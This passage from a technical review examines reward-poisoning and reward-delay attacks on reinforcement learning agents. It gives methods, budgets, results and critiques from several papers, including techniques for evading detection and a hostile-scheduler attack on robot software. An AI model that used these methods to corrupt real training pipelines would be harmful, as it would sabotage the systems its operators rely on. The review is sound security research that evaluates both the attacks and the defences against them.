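Here Δ is positive in both cases. The printed definition of the second attack combines a negative Δ with the minus sign, which would reward the agent for disobeying. This appears to be a mistake, since the paper's text and proof describe a penalty. For continuous actions, the attacker treats two actions as equal if they lie within a chosen radius of each other.

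Xu and colleagues explain the two attacks with a maze. In the evasion attack, the attacker picks a random direction at every location and penalises the agent for taking it. Suppose the only way out passes through ten crossroads with four directions each. The chance that the attacker penalises the correct direction at at least one crossroads is 1 − (3/4)¹⁰, or about 94%. If the penalty outweighs the reward for getting out, the agent will learn to stay inside.

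The evasion attack achieves little in a maze without walls, because the agent can walk around a forbidden step. The inducing attack works better here. It amounts to placing a random arrow on every square and penalising the agent whenever it goes another way. An agent that follows the arrows will probably end up in a loop or against the edge, and the attacker then only has to punish its occasional attempts to leave.

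Non-adaptive attacks were slow on the five-state chain because the attacker wanted the agent to take a particular action at a wall it rarely reached. An untargeted attacker applies penalties wherever the agent is, so it does not have to bring the agent to a remote state.

### Results on eight control tasks

Xu and colleagues tested the attacks on eight standard simulations. In four of them, the agent chooses among a few discrete actions: CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart), LunarLander (landing a spacecraft), MountainCar (driving a weak car out of a valley) and Acrobot (swinging up a jointed pendulum). The learners for these were two variants of DQN, dueling and double dueling. In the other four (HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Swimmer), the agent moves a simulated body by applying continuous forces, and the learners were DDPG, TD3, SAC and PPO.

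They repeated every experiment ten times, with 80,000 to 600,000 training steps per run, and let the attacker change between 0.5% and 20% of the steps. An appendix gives results for 0.1%. They scored each run by the best policy the agent had at any checkpoint. This is a demanding test for the attacker, because one good policy early in training is enough to make the attack look like a failure.

The attacker also faced a limit B on each change and a limit on the total change per episode. For Hopper, these limits were 25 and 2,500. A very good Hopper policy earns about 4 per step, so each penalty was roughly six times the reward it distorted. Across the eight tasks, B was between 3.3 and 6.7 times the range of the average reward per step. Xu and colleagues chose values this high because smaller ones might not affect learning at all.

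In most cases, the random attack left the agent about as good as it would have been anyway, while the other two did serious damage. These are the average scores on Hopper, where the unattacked agents reached about 3,500:

| Learner and attack | 0.1% of steps | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, random | 3,468 | 3,414 | 3,355 | 3,492 |
| SAC, evasion | 3,463 | 3,335 | 2,220 | 55 |
| SAC, inducing | 3,397 | 3,489 | 2,224 | 2,901 |
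| TD3, random | 3,580 | 3,524 | 3,482 | 3,021 |
| TD3, evasion | 3,443 | 2,845 | 159 | 23 |
| TD3, inducing | 3,452 | 3,072 | 963 | 1,501 |

When the attacker could change 2% of the steps, or 12,000 out of 600,000, the evasion attack prevented both agents from learning to hop at all. With 0.1% it did almost nothing, probably because the attacker ran out of changes before the agent had settled into the false task. The inducing attack did worse with 2% than with 1%. Chance may explain much of this odd result, since each figure comes from only ten runs.

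Neither attack was better everywhere. The evasion attack did much more harm to DDPG on HalfCheetah, and the inducing attack did more to dueling DQN on MountainCar. An attacker who does not know the algorithm or the task therefore cannot know in advance which attack to use.

Both attacks failed in a few cases, including LunarLander with dueling DQN. Xu and colleagues suggest that the learner may not have met their assumption. If so, the attacks failed because it learned the false task poorly, which would be a poor defence. But they had chosen the length of training so that agents would converge without an attack, so a general inability to learn does not fully explain the failure. The penalty may also have been too small. It was 3.3 times the range of the average reward, the lowest ratio of the eight, although a ratio of 3.5 was enough on HalfCheetah.

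Other measurements support Xu and colleagues' account of how the attacks work. On MountainCar, the agents almost stopped taking the penalised actions after the first few rounds of training. In the tasks with discrete actions, small values of the penalty Δ had little effect, larger ones had more, and increases beyond a certain point made no difference. This is what one would expect if the penalty only has to be large enough to make certain actions unattractive.

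### Steering the agent towards a chosen policy

The inducing attack makes the agent follow a random policy. An attacker can use the same method to teach a particular one, as Xu and Singh (2023), in *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed. With discrete actions, the attacker simply replaces the random π† with the target policy. With continuous actions, the penalty grows with the distance from the target action:

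δ = −Δ · d(a, π†(s))

Here d is the distance between the two actions divided by the largest possible distance, so the penalty ranges from 0 when the actions match to Δ when they are as far apart as possible.

Xu and Singh call this the "adaptive target attack", but it is non-adaptive in Zhang and colleagues' terms because the same action in the same state incurs the same penalty throughout training.

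The sliding scale helps the agent find the target. If every action outside a small neighbourhood of the target receives the same penalty, an agent far from the target can't tell from the penalty which way to move. A larger neighbourhood is easier to find, but the agent may stop at its edge. Xu and Singh tried two neighbourhood sizes, and both did worse than the sliding scale.

They also tried a "greedy" attack, which adds Δ to the reward for the target action and subtracts it from the reward for any other. This attack changes every reward, so it quickly exhausts any limit on the total change. The agent then receives true rewards for the target actions, which contradict what it has learned, and it drifts away from them. Under the sliding penalty, the rewards for the target actions were already true, so the agent sees no difference when the attack ends until it happens to explore other actions.

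Xu and Singh prove that their attack is optimal among those whose false rewards are fixed, make the target policy optimal, and differ from the true rewards by no more than Δ · d. Of these attacks, theirs gives the target policy the largest possible lead over other policies, because it penalizes every departure from the target policy as heavily as the limit allows. The theorem doesn't cover attackers who respond to what the agent has learned.

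The results varied widely. On Acrobot, with a random target policy, the average distance between the agent's actions and the target fell from 0.68 without an attack to 0.02 with one, with an average reward change of 0.10 per step. On Walker2d, with a moderately good target policy, the distance fell only from 0.50 to 0.33, although the attacker changed the reward by an average of 9.9 per step. That change is about twice the 4.6 per step earned by the expert policy Xu and Singh trained for this task, so the attacker's budget was not small in any ordinary sense.

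Their measure of success is also more lenient than Zhang and colleagues', because it counts only states that the agent visits during training. On the five-state chain, an unattacked agent that always heads for the goal would match the target policy on nearly every step, since it would hardly ever reach the one state where the target and optimal policies differ.

### What an attacker gains by knowing more

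Sun, Huo and Huang (2020), in *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics*, give their attacker more information. They mainly attack algorithms that collect a batch of experience, use it to update the policy and then discard it. The attacker knows the update rule and sees the whole batch before the learner does. It may alter only a limited number of batches, and each only by a limited amount, so the method, VA2C-P, has to determine which batches are worth altering and how to alter them.

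The attacker tests small reward changes by applying the learner's own update rule to a copy of the learner's policy, to see which changes would make the next policy worse. To estimate how good that policy would really be, the attacker also trains a value network on the true rewards. Sun and colleagues call this network the adversarial critic.

VA2C-P chooses which batches to alter using the idea of an update's stability radius, the smallest amount of poison that can shift the resulting policy by more than a set distance in some state. An update with a small radius is fragile. In practice, rather than calculating the radius, VA2C-P fixes the amount of poison, calculates how far the policy would move, and attacks if the shift is large compared with those for earlier batches.

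Sun and colleagues tested four algorithms in five environments. Random reward changes did little harm, and in some cases the agent learned better with them. Calculated changes to randomly chosen batches did more harm, and choosing the batches by their fragility did more still in almost every case. The attack was weaker in their "black-box" version, where the attacker cannot see the learner's weights and has to train a substitute. That attacker still knows the update rule, so this is not a black-box attack by the standard of Xu and colleagues.

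Xu and colleagues compared that version with their own evasion attack, using the code and the limits of Sun and colleagues. The learner was PPO on Swimmer, trained for 600 episodes:

| Attack | Average reward per episode |
|---|---|
| None | 30.07 |
| VA2C-P, black-box version | 25.49 |
| Evasion, forbidding a random policy's actions | 14.75 |
| Evasion, forbidding a medium policy's actions | 7.08 |
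| Evasion, forbidding an expert policy's actions | −2.16 |

The evasion attack did more damage than VA2C-P, even though its attacker knew less. It was also 52 times faster to compute, taking 136 seconds against 7,050. It may have done more damage because VA2C-P plans only one update ahead, so its changes to successive batches may push the learner toward different behaviors, whereas a fixed false task always pushes it toward the same one. However, this was a single test on one task, reported in the paper that introduced one of the two attacks, and PPO learned poorly in this code even without interference. When Xu and Singh later compared their targeted attack with VA2C-P on the same task, the two were about equally effective.

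The last two rows show that already having a good policy helped the attacker, who could use it to forbid the actions that matter most. In this test, knowing how to do the task well helped more than knowing how the learner updates its policy. However, the attacker would first have to train an agent on the task to get such a policy.

Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, study an attacker who starts with no knowledge of the task or the learners. The attacker faces many learners in turn, such as the virtual assistants of different users. Their attack, U2, uses the first few learners only to gather information and then attacks the rest.

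An attacker who knew the task could calculate the right penalty for each action separately. Actions that belong to the target policy get no penalty. For any other action, the penalty is

max(0, Q†(s, a) − V†(s) + margin)

V†(s) is the value of following the target policy from state s, and Q†(s, a) is the value of taking action a once and following the target policy afterwards. The penalty therefore cancels any gain from deviating and adds a margin, which is larger for states that the agent seldom visits. In room A, if the target is to leave, the penalty is 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31 plus the margin. Xu and colleagues' attacker has to guess one Δ for all states. The attack fails if the guess is too low, and every penalty is larger than necessary if it is too high.

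To learn the task, U2 replaces all the rewards of the first learners with coin flips, 0 or 1 with equal probability. All actions are then equally good, but a learner that neglected one could not distinguish this task from another in which that action was slightly better, and it would do badly in the other task. A learner that reliably finds good policies must therefore try every action often enough. The attacker records what happens, uses the records to work out which versions of the task are still plausible, and chooses penalties large enough for all of them.

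Rakhsha and colleagues prove that U2's average cost approaches that of an attacker who knew the task from the start, provided there are enough learners and each trains for long enough. So in the long run, knowing the task in advance spares the attacker little more than the exploration.

The exploration phase can require an enormous amount of data, though. Suppose a thousand learners face a task with five states, two actions, γ = 0.9 and rewards that span a range of 1. If the noise is at the low end of what the theorem allows, and the attacker accepts a 5% failure parameter and penalties up to 0.1 larger than necessary, the rule for ending the phase requires more than 1.6 billion observations of every action in every state. A practical attacker would have to stop much earlier and do without the guarantee. The theorem also assumes that every policy visits every state with positive probability,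 which excludes tasks like the five-state chain, where an agent that always moves right never sees the wall. An attacker who has already watched many learners can skip the exploration phase.

Attackers can also use information about the learner's progress. *When Critics Disagree* (2026) describes an attack on SAC, which trains two networks to estimate the same Q-values. The attacker changes the reward only when the two estimates are far apart, on the theory that the learner is then uncertain and easy to influence. Unlike the "adaptive target attack", this attack is adaptive in the strict sense, because it responds to the learner's estimates during training.

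### Whether a small budget makes an attack stealthy

Xu and colleagues say they limit the changes per step, per episode and over all of training "to ensure stealthiness". Xu and Singh give the same reason for their limits. But neither paper tests the attacks against a detector, so the experiments show that the attacks work within those limits, but not whether they would go unnoticed.

Some of the changes would be easy to see. In MountainCar, the true reward is −1 at every step, but with B = 2.5 a penalised step gives −3.5. An engineer who knew the rules would need to see only one such reward to notice that something was wrong. Xu and colleagues also state that they kept the total change per episode below the difference between the best and worst possible scores, but their figures contradict this for three tasks. The limit was 200 on MountainCar, where the difference is 100; 500 on Acrobot,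 where it is 400; and 500 on CartPole, where it is also 500.

Keeping the false rewards within the natural range would avoid such obvious signs, but it can make the attack impossible. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example in which rewards must stay between 0 and 1 and the reward-poisoning methods it examines cannot make the attacker's chosen action the best one. Where rewards come from people's ratings or moods, there may be no fixed rule to check them against, so false rewards would be harder to recognise.

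The limits can even make an attack easier to notice. A penalty that applies every time is consistent, which is why Huang and Zhu called their fixed falsifications stealthy. But once the attacker reaches the limit for an episode, the same action in the same state earns its true reward again. In *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, Wang, Wang and Wang (2024) use a statistical test to look for this kind of inconsistency in bandit problems. The test detected existing attacks even though the total change those attacks needed was small relative to the length of training. They also point out that earlier studies of reward poisoning in reinforcement learning, including that of Sun and colleagues, had not considered that the victim might be looking for an attack.

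An attacker can make each change smaller by raising the rewards for the actions it wants the agent to take, as well as lowering the rewards for other actions. Xu and colleagues note that this reduces B but greatly increases C, because the agent takes the wanted actions most of the time.

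## Why some environments are cheap to poison and others are not

Xu and colleagues' attacks needed to change few rewards because the learner soon stopped taking the penalised actions. In some environments, however, no attack that penalises only unwanted actions can work, and the attacker has to keep changing rewards for as long as the learner trains. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues devised a test that distinguishes these two kinds of environment for tasks with a particular mathematical structure.

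### What counts as a cheap attack

The learner trains for T episodes of H steps each. An environment is attackable for a given target policy if an attacker can make any no-regret learner follow that policy in almost every episode, with a total absolute change to the rewards that grows more slowly than T. If the total change grows like √T, for example, an attack on a hundred times as many episodes needs only ten times as much change.

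A learner is "no-regret" if its average regret per episode shrinks towards zero. The agent in the four rooms is not no-regret if its ε stays at 0.1, because it would take the worse option in A in one episode out of twenty forever. The attacker would have to punish it each time.

To keep the total change to rewards small, an attacker also has to leave the rewards for target actions almost unchanged, because the learner ends up taking those actions in nearly every episode. The attacker can then only make the alternatives look worse, which is sometimes impossible.

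### When rewards cannot go low enough

*Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two states, X and Y, and episodes of two steps. In each state the agent can stay or switch to the other. Staying earns 0.25 in X and 0.6 in Y, and switching earns 1 from either state. Both the true rewards and the attacker's false ones must lie between 0 and 1. The attacker wants the agent to always stay.

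An agent that starts in X and stays there earns 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If it switches to Y and then stays, it earns 1 + 0.6 = 1.6. The attacker can lower the switching reward from 1 to 0 but no further, so switching still earns 0.6, which is 0.1 more than staying in X. Lowering the 0.6 would close the gap, but staying in Y is one of the target actions, so the attacker would have to alter the reward in every episode that starts in Y.

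The problem disappears without the limits on rewards. For example, reporting −0.5 for switching makes the detour through Y worth only 0.1. Rangi and colleagues designed an attack for this case that requires no prior knowledge of the environment. The attacker estimates the rewards along the way and, whenever the learner takes an unwanted action, reports a reward so low that even the best continuation could not make up for it. The total amount of manipulation grows like √T, apart from logarithmic factors, if the learner's regret does.

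The attacker can still succeed within the limits if it overrides actions as well as rewards. When an agent in X tries to switch, the attacker makes it stay and reports a reward of 0, so the attempt leads to a total of 0.25 instead of 0.5. Overriding the action alone is not enough, because the agent would then receive the true reward of 0.25 for staying and the two choices would tie.

### When lowering one reward raises another

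Wang, Xu and Wang (2021), in *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?*, found a different obstacle in bandit problems where each option has known features. In their example, the reward is a weighted sum of two features, with both true weights equal to 1, but the learner is not given these weights.

| Option | Features | True reward | Reward if the first weight is w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
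| 2 | (1, 2) | 3 | w + 2 |
| 3 | (−1, 2) | 1 | 2 − w |

The attacker wants the learner, LinUCB, to choose option 1. LinUCB estimates two weights from all the rewards it has received and uses them to predict the reward for every option. If it chooses option 1 almost every time, it will learn that the second weight is 1, and a few false rewards for the other options cannot change that, so the attacker can influence only the first weight, w. But the predictions for options 2 and 3 always add up to 4, so at least one of them is 2 or more, which is higher than the prediction for option 1. Any false reward that lowers the prediction for option 2 raises the prediction for option 3 by the same amount. If option 3 did not exist, the attacker could push w down to −2, which would lower the prediction for option 2 to 0.

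This protection depends on the learner. An attacker could easily mislead a learner that ignored the features and kept a separate average for each option, by reporting 0 for options 2 and 3. Wang and colleagues call an environment unattackable if at least one no-regret learner resists every cheap attack, even if others do not. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues adopt the same definition but describe such "intrinsic robustness" as "independent of the learning algorithm", which is misleading because a defender still has to choose a learner that resists.

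### The attackability program

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues extended this analysis to linear MDPs, in which actions also have later consequences. In a linear MDP, each action a in each state s has a list of d features, φ(s, a). The expected reward at step h is a weighted sum of these features, φ(s, a) · θₕ. The probability distribution over the next state is a mixture of d fixed distributions, in proportions given by the features. The Q-values are therefore also weighted sums of the features.

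The features can be any function of the state and action, including the output of a neural network. A table is the special case in which each state-action pair has its own feature, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for all others.

The attacker looks for false reward weights θ† that give the target policy π† the largest possible lead, ε, over the alternatives:

maximise ε, subject to

Q†(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q†(s, a) + ε

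φ(s, π†(s)) · θ†ₕ = φ(s, π†(s)) · θₕ

‖θ†ₕ‖ ≤ √d

The condition on Q† requires the target action to beat every other action by at least ε under the false rewards, in every state that the target policy visits. The equation keeps the true rewards for the target actions in those states, so the attacker changes no rewards while the learner follows the target policy. The limit on the length of θ† bounds the false rewards. The attacker's problem is a convex quadratic program, which standard software solves efficiently.

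The margin, ε*, is the largest lead the attacker can give the target action. If it is positive, the environment is attackable. If it is negative, some other action looks better than the target action somewhere, whatever the attacker does. If it is zero, the attacker can at best create a tie, which gives the learner no reason to choose the target action almost every time. For the three options above, ε* is −1, which the attacker reaches at w = 0.

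In the example with X and Y, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give ε* as −0.1, the difference between 0.5 and 0.6. This is correct only if some episodes start in Y and the false rewards stay within the range of 0 to 1 that Rangi and colleagues assumed. If all episodes start in X, the target policy never visits Y, so the attacker can cut the reward for staying there to 0, and ε* rises to 0.25. The program's own limit is looser than the 0 to 1 range. With four features, it restricts the length of θ† to 2, which would allow a reward of −0.5 for switching and a margin of at least 0.4.

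### Why the margin decides the outcome

Suppose ε* is positive, and the attacker reports the false rewards whenever the learner departs from the target policy. The target policy then looks best to the learner, and every episode with a departure adds at least ε* to its regret. If its total regret after T episodes is R, it departed in at most R/ε* of them. Since R grows more slowly than T, so do the number of departures and the cost of the attack. A smaller ε* allows more departures, so the cost can be high at first even if the cost per episode is low in the long run.

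When the margin is negative, the proof shows that no attack that falsifies few rewards can succeed against one no-regret learner, LSVI-UCB. This algorithm fits its Q-values to the data by regression and adds a bonus for actions whose features it has rarely seen, so that it will try them. Suppose such an attack succeeded. Nearly all of the learner's data would then come from the target policy with its true rewards, and the few false rewards would barely affect its estimates for the target actions. Yet the learner would have to prefer those actions to all others, even with the bonuses. One could then convert its learned weights into false rewards that meet all the conditions of the program with a margin of at least zero. This contradicts the assumption that the largest possible margin is negative.

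The full proof covers only negative margins, while the case of ε* = 0 rests on a brief argument in the main text. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call the learner "vanilla LSVI-UCB", but they modified it. The original algorithm pulls its weights towards zero with a constant strength of 1, but in their version the strength grows with the square root of the number of episodes. This keeps the weights small enough to satisfy the program. They prove that the modified learner is still no-regret, with regret of at most order T^(3/4). They do not prove that standard learners in general resist attacks when the margin is negative.

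An environment can be classed as unattackable even if an attack needs only small changes to the rewards. In the example with X and Y, the attacker could lower the reward for staying in Y at the second step from 0.6 to just under 0.5. Together with a reward of 0 for switching, this makes staying the best choice everywhere. The attacker has to make this change of just over 0.1 in every episode that starts in Y. If only one episode in a thousand starts there, the changes add up to about 2 over 20,000 episodes, plus the changes needed to punish exploratory moves. The total is proportional to T, so the environment counts as robust, but such a small total would deter few attackers.

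The margin also applies to only one target policy at a time. A defender who wanted a general guarantee would have to check every harmful policy, and with 20 states, five actions and ten steps there are 5²⁰⁰ policies in all. An attacker may also be content with a policy close to the original target. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues extend the program to sets of acceptable policies, provided they all visit the same states.

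### How the margin relates to the per-step threshold

The non-adaptive attack of Zhang and colleagues, who limited each change instead of the total cost, shifts the Q-values of wanted and unwanted actions by 2Δ/(1 + γ) relative to each other. The margin is whatever remains after this has closed the largest gap:

ε = 2Δ/(1 + γ) − largest gap = 2(Δ − Δ3)/(1 + γ)

For the five-state chain with Δ = 0.2, this gives 0.072, the lead of hitting the wall over stepping away.

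This margin is only loosely connected to ε*, although Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues equate the two and conclude that their program covers the older result. The equation gives the margin of one particular attack, which need not be the largest possible. At Δ = 0.11 it gives −0.023, although a better fixed attack works on the chain once Δ exceeds about 0.103. The older attack also changes the rewards for wanted actions, so the program's equation rules it out. At Δ = 0.2, that attack adds 0.135 every time the agent hits the wall, so the total change it makes to the rewards keeps growing. The derivation in the appendix also replaces the divisor 1 − γ with 1 + γ without explanation.

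### Attacking an unfamiliar environment

An attacker must know the true rewards and transitions to set up the program. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also describe a two-stage attack for an attacker who knows the features but has to estimate the rest while the learner trains.

In the first stage, which lasts T₁ episodes, the attacker teaches the learner to follow the target policy by any available means, including false rewards for the target actions. The attacker looks for a way to score actions from their features so that the target action ranks above every alternative in all relevant states. It then turns each score into a reward by subtracting an estimate of the next state's score. When the learner adds the next state's value back in, it arrives at roughly the intended ranking.

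Once the learner has adopted the policy, the attacker can observe many runs of it. The attacker sees the true rewards before replacing them, and uses them to estimate how much better the other actions are than the target actions. In the second stage, the attacker subtracts enough from the other actions' rewards to cancel this advantage, with an allowance for error. The target actions receive their true rewards again, apart from temporary corrections that offset the false rewards from the first stage.

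Leaving out constants and logarithms, the total cost is at most

H · T₁ + d^(3/2) · H^(5/2) · |S| · (√(T · T₁) + T/√T₁)

A longer first stage improves the estimates but costs more and leaves more false data in the learner's memory. With T₁ = √T, both terms in the brackets equal T^(3/4), so the total cost is of that order.

This result holds only under demanding conditions. The learner must be of a specific type that builds a model of the transitions and plans optimistically with it. The first stage must succeed within T₁ episodes, and both stages must achieve margins of order 1/|S|. The relevant states must include every state the learner can reach, and the learner's data must cover the features well enough for accurate estimates. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also assume without proof a limit on how much the false data from the first stage disturb the learner in the second. The algorithm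 returns "non-attackable" if either stage fails, but Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues acknowledge that a different attack might still work.

The bound is too loose to predict how much a real attack would have to change the rewards. With 20 states, ten features and ten steps, it takes more than 10¹⁷ episodes for the bound to fall below the total change from altering every reward by the maximum of 1.

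### Tests on learned versions of control tasks

Few realistic tasks are linear in any known features, so in their experiments Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues used CTRL, which trains neural networks to find features in which a task is approximately linear. They applied it to three simulated control tasks. The attacker wants the robot in HalfCheetah to run backwards, the car in MountainCar to climb the opposite hill, and the pendulum in Pendulum to stay at 90 degrees instead of upright. They also tested FrozenLake, a grid of 64 squares on which the attacker wants the agent to miss its goal.

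CTRL involves chance, so each run produces different features, and the same task can come out as vulnerable in one run and robust in another. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues repeated the runs until they had 100 versions of each kind for every task. They then carried out the white-box attack on each version for up to 20,000 episodes. The table shows how often the outcome matched the prediction:

| Task | Predicted vulnerable: cost levelled off | Predicted vulnerable: attacker's goal reached | Predicted robust: cost did not level off | Predicted robust: goal not reached |
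|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |
| FrozenLake | 100% | 98% | 100% | 93% |

The criteria were lenient. The cost counted as having levelled off if the later running totals lay mostly below a straight line fitted to the first 500 steps. An attack that cost 10 per episode at first and then a steady 5 would pass, even though its total would keep growing in proportion to T. In MountainCar, the attack counted as successful if the car's average position was to the left of its starting point, whether or not it climbed the hill.

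Some of the agreement also follows from the attack's design, because the white-box attack uses the false rewards that the program itself produces. If ε* is zero or negative, the target policy is not strictly the best one under those rewards, so a good learner will not necessarily adopt it. The results therefore show that this attack usually fails in the versions predicted to be robust, but a different attack might have done better. Even this one reached its goal in 7% to 12% of those versions, which is consistent with the theorem, which allows an attack to succeed at a cost proportional to T.

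Small errors in the model of the environment can also change the classification. In a separate test, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues generated random linear MDPs, added noise to them and recalculated ε*. Noise in the transitions never changed the sign of ε*. Noise in the rewards seldom did when ε* was more than 0.1 away from zero, but when it was closer, the prediction held in only 60% of cases at the highest noise level. Even a little noise in the features often reversed the sign. Errors in the features matter most here because CTRL has to approximate them, but the researchers give no figures for this case.

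The theorem does not account for such errors, so it guarantees nothing about the original nonlinear tasks. HalfCheetah itself cannot be both vulnerable and robust to the same target policy, yet 100 of its learned versions were vulnerable and 100 were robust. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues acknowledge in the body of the paper that there may be no guarantee for the original environment. But in their conclusion they write that the program accurately predicts the success of attacks in the original environments, and that intrinsic robustness "remains a strong safeguard against reward poisoning in applied RL systems".

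The earlier caveat fits the evidence better. An engineer could still use the program to look for weaknesses, since a positive margin comes with a specific attack to test on the real system. A negative margin is much weaker evidence of safety, because it depends on whether the features are accurate, which learner is used, and whether the attacker is unwilling to keep altering rewards.

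## Delaying rewards instead of changing them

All the attacks described so far make rewards larger or smaller than they should be. *Reward Delay Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Feng and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who controls only when each reward arrives, not its value. Q-learning assumes that each reward results from the action just before it, so the agent credits a late reward to its most recent action.

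### How a late reward misleads the agent

Suppose a robot drives up to three machines in a row. At each machine it can press a green button, which earns 1, or a red button, which earns 0. Driving up to the first machine earns 0. On its first trip, the robot presses green, red and green, but an attacker delays every reward by one step. The first press therefore receives the 0 for driving up, the second receives the 1 for the first press, and the third receives the 0 for the second.

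If the table starts at zero, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the update at the second machine is

Q(machine 2, red) ← 0.5 · 0 + 0.5 · [ 1 + 0.9 · 0 ] = 0.5

| Action | True reward | Estimate without the delay | Reward received | Estimate with the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green at machine 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Red at machine 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Green at machine 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The robot now prefers the red button at the second machine, although every number it received was a genuine reward.

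If the delay continues, the robot stops learning the opposite of the truth. The reward that arrives at the second machine depends on the button pressed at the first, but the second machine looks the same whichever button that was. If the robot presses buttons at random over many trips, its estimates for the two buttons at each machine end up about equal, and only chance decides between them.

Some delays do no harm. If the coin's reward in the four rooms arrives one step late, the agent credits it to walking out of D. But the agent can only reach D by passing the coin, so it still learns to walk forward. In A, walking forward is now worth 0.9³ = 0.729, compared with 0.5 for leaving. A delay does the most damage when the agent can no longer tell what it did to earn the reward from the state it is in when the reward arrives.

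### What the attacker controls and knows

Sarkar and colleagues assume that the attacker has taken over the scheduler, the part of the software that decides which computation runs when. One of their examples is a car that learns to stay in its lane on a test track. The car's own software computes the reward from camera and positioning data, so a hostile scheduler can postpone that computation. They consider such a takeover realistic because ROS 2, a common software framework for robots, has few security checks and lets users replace the scheduler.

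The attacker stores recent rewards and, in most of the experiments, can hold each one for up to eight steps. In one version, the reward delay attack, it can deliver stored rewards in any order and drop some of them. In the other, the reward shifting attack, it must preserve their order. It waits until it has stored eight rewards, drops some of the oldest and releases the rest in sequence. The learner matches rewards to its states and actions in the order they arrive, so each dropped reward misaligns the later ones.

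The attacker can read the learner's memory but cannot write to it. At every step it sees the learner's current Q-network and latest experience, as well as its own store. Sarkar and colleagues suggest two ways to get this access. One is to control the core of the operating system, but an attacker with that much power could probably overwrite the rewards too. The other is a side-channel attack, which infers the contents of memory from indirect traces such as processor cache use. It would have to recover a whole network that changes with every update, which they assume is possible but do not demonstrate.

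### How the attacker chooses which reward to deliver

Like Zhang and colleagues, Sarkar and colleagues model the attack as a separate MDP. A second deep Q-network learns which stored reward to deliver while the victim is training, so the attacker needs no training beforehand. The attacker's real objective is the victim's final behaviour, which becomes known only when training ends, so Sarkar and colleagues give the attacker a substitute reward at every step.

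For an untargeted attack, this substitute is

−Σ π′(s, a) · Q(s, a)

The sum is over all actions a. Q is the learner's current estimate, and π′ is the probability that the learner would choose each action after an update with the delivered reward. A softmax function converts the updated estimates into probabilities, giving higher estimates higher probabilities. Suppose the learner currently rates two actions at 1 and 0. If the learner would choose the higher-rated action with probability 0.7 after receiving one reward, the attacker scores −0.7. If another reward would reduce that probability to 0.4, the attacker scores −0.4 and prefers to deliver that reward.

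This measure uses the learner's own estimates to tell good actions from bad ones. It makes sense while those estimates are roughly right, but once the attack has corrupted them, pushing the learner away from the action it rates highest may no longer lower its performance.

For a targeted attack, the attacker receives +1 if the update moves the learner's action probabilities closer to the target policy in the current state, and −1 if it moves them further away. Sarkar and colleagues also tried a simple rule that requires no training. In states where the attacker wants a particular action, the attacker delivers the largest stored reward if the learner prefers that action and the smallest otherwise. In all other states, the attacker delivers a random stored reward.

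As printed, the rule depends on the action the learner rates highest, which is not always the one it has just taken. If the learner took the target action only to explore, the rule would punish it. The accompanying text refers instead to how the learner acts, which is probably what was intended.

### Results on Pong and Breakout

Sarkar and colleagues tested the attacks on two Atari games, Pong and Breakout. The learner and the attacker both used Double DQN with a dueling network. One baseline attacker delivered a random reward from the store at each step, and the other delayed every reward by the same number of steps.

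The untargeted attack almost entirely prevented the learner from learning. The learner's score was close to −21 in Pong, the worst possible result, and close to 0 in Breakout. But the two baselines did about as much damage, so the attacker gained almost nothing from reading the learner's network. Raising the maximum delay from eight steps to sixteen made the attack only slightly more effective. When agents that had already learned to play well continued to train with delayed rewards, their scores also fell rapidly, even under the naive attacks.

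Targeted attacks were harder. Sarkar and colleagues tried to make the agent stay still in situations where a well-trained agent would move, and measured how often it did. Random and fixed delays succeeded no more often than chance. The trained attacker did much better and improved with training, and the simple rule also worked well. Allowing longer delays made no difference. An attacker who wants a particular outcome therefore does benefit from seeing what the learner has learned.

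However, the target was easy. An agent that never moved would get a perfect success rate, so the experiment does not show that delays can teach an agent to behave differently in different situations. Having to use genuine rewards also limits the attacker. Most rewards in Pong are 0, so the store often contains only zeros.

### Why eight steps can be enough

Rewards are often delayed even without an attacker, and other learners have coped with much longer delays. In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) delayed every reward by a constant number of steps in four simulated control tasks. The performance of two algorithms, D4PG and DMPO, dropped significantly only when the delay approached 100 steps, except on harder tasks such as making a humanoid walk, where it fell quickly.

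The tasks probably explain much of this difference. A robot that is walking well now was probably walking well eight steps ago, so a late reward still goes to a similar action. In Pong, the rewards that matter come when the ball leaves the screen, and eight steps later the picture may look much the same whichever side won the point, apart from the score. The robot with the three machines had the same problem. The learning algorithms also differed. D4PG, for instance, adds up the rewards from several steps in each update, so it depends less on matching each reward to exactly the right step.

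### What timestamps prevent

The simplest defence that Sarkar and colleagues consider is to put a secure timestamp on incoming sensor data and reject any reward that is older than the one before it. This prevents the attacker from reordering rewards, for example by saving a high reward and delivering it after several newer ones, but it does not prevent the reward shifting attack. The delay in the three-machine example would also pass the check, because the rewards all arrive in order, one step late.

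The check helped very little. Under the shifting attack, the Pong score was still about −20 and the Breakout score was far below normal. Random shifts were also damaging, but the trained attacker was now clearly more effective. Targeted shifting also succeeded more often than random shifting, and its lead grew during training.

These results show that one use of timestamps is weak. A learner could also use them to match each reward to the action taken at that time, and wait for late rewards. The attacker could still drop rewards or delay training, but could no longer transfer a reward from one action to another. Sarkar and colleagues did not test this approach.

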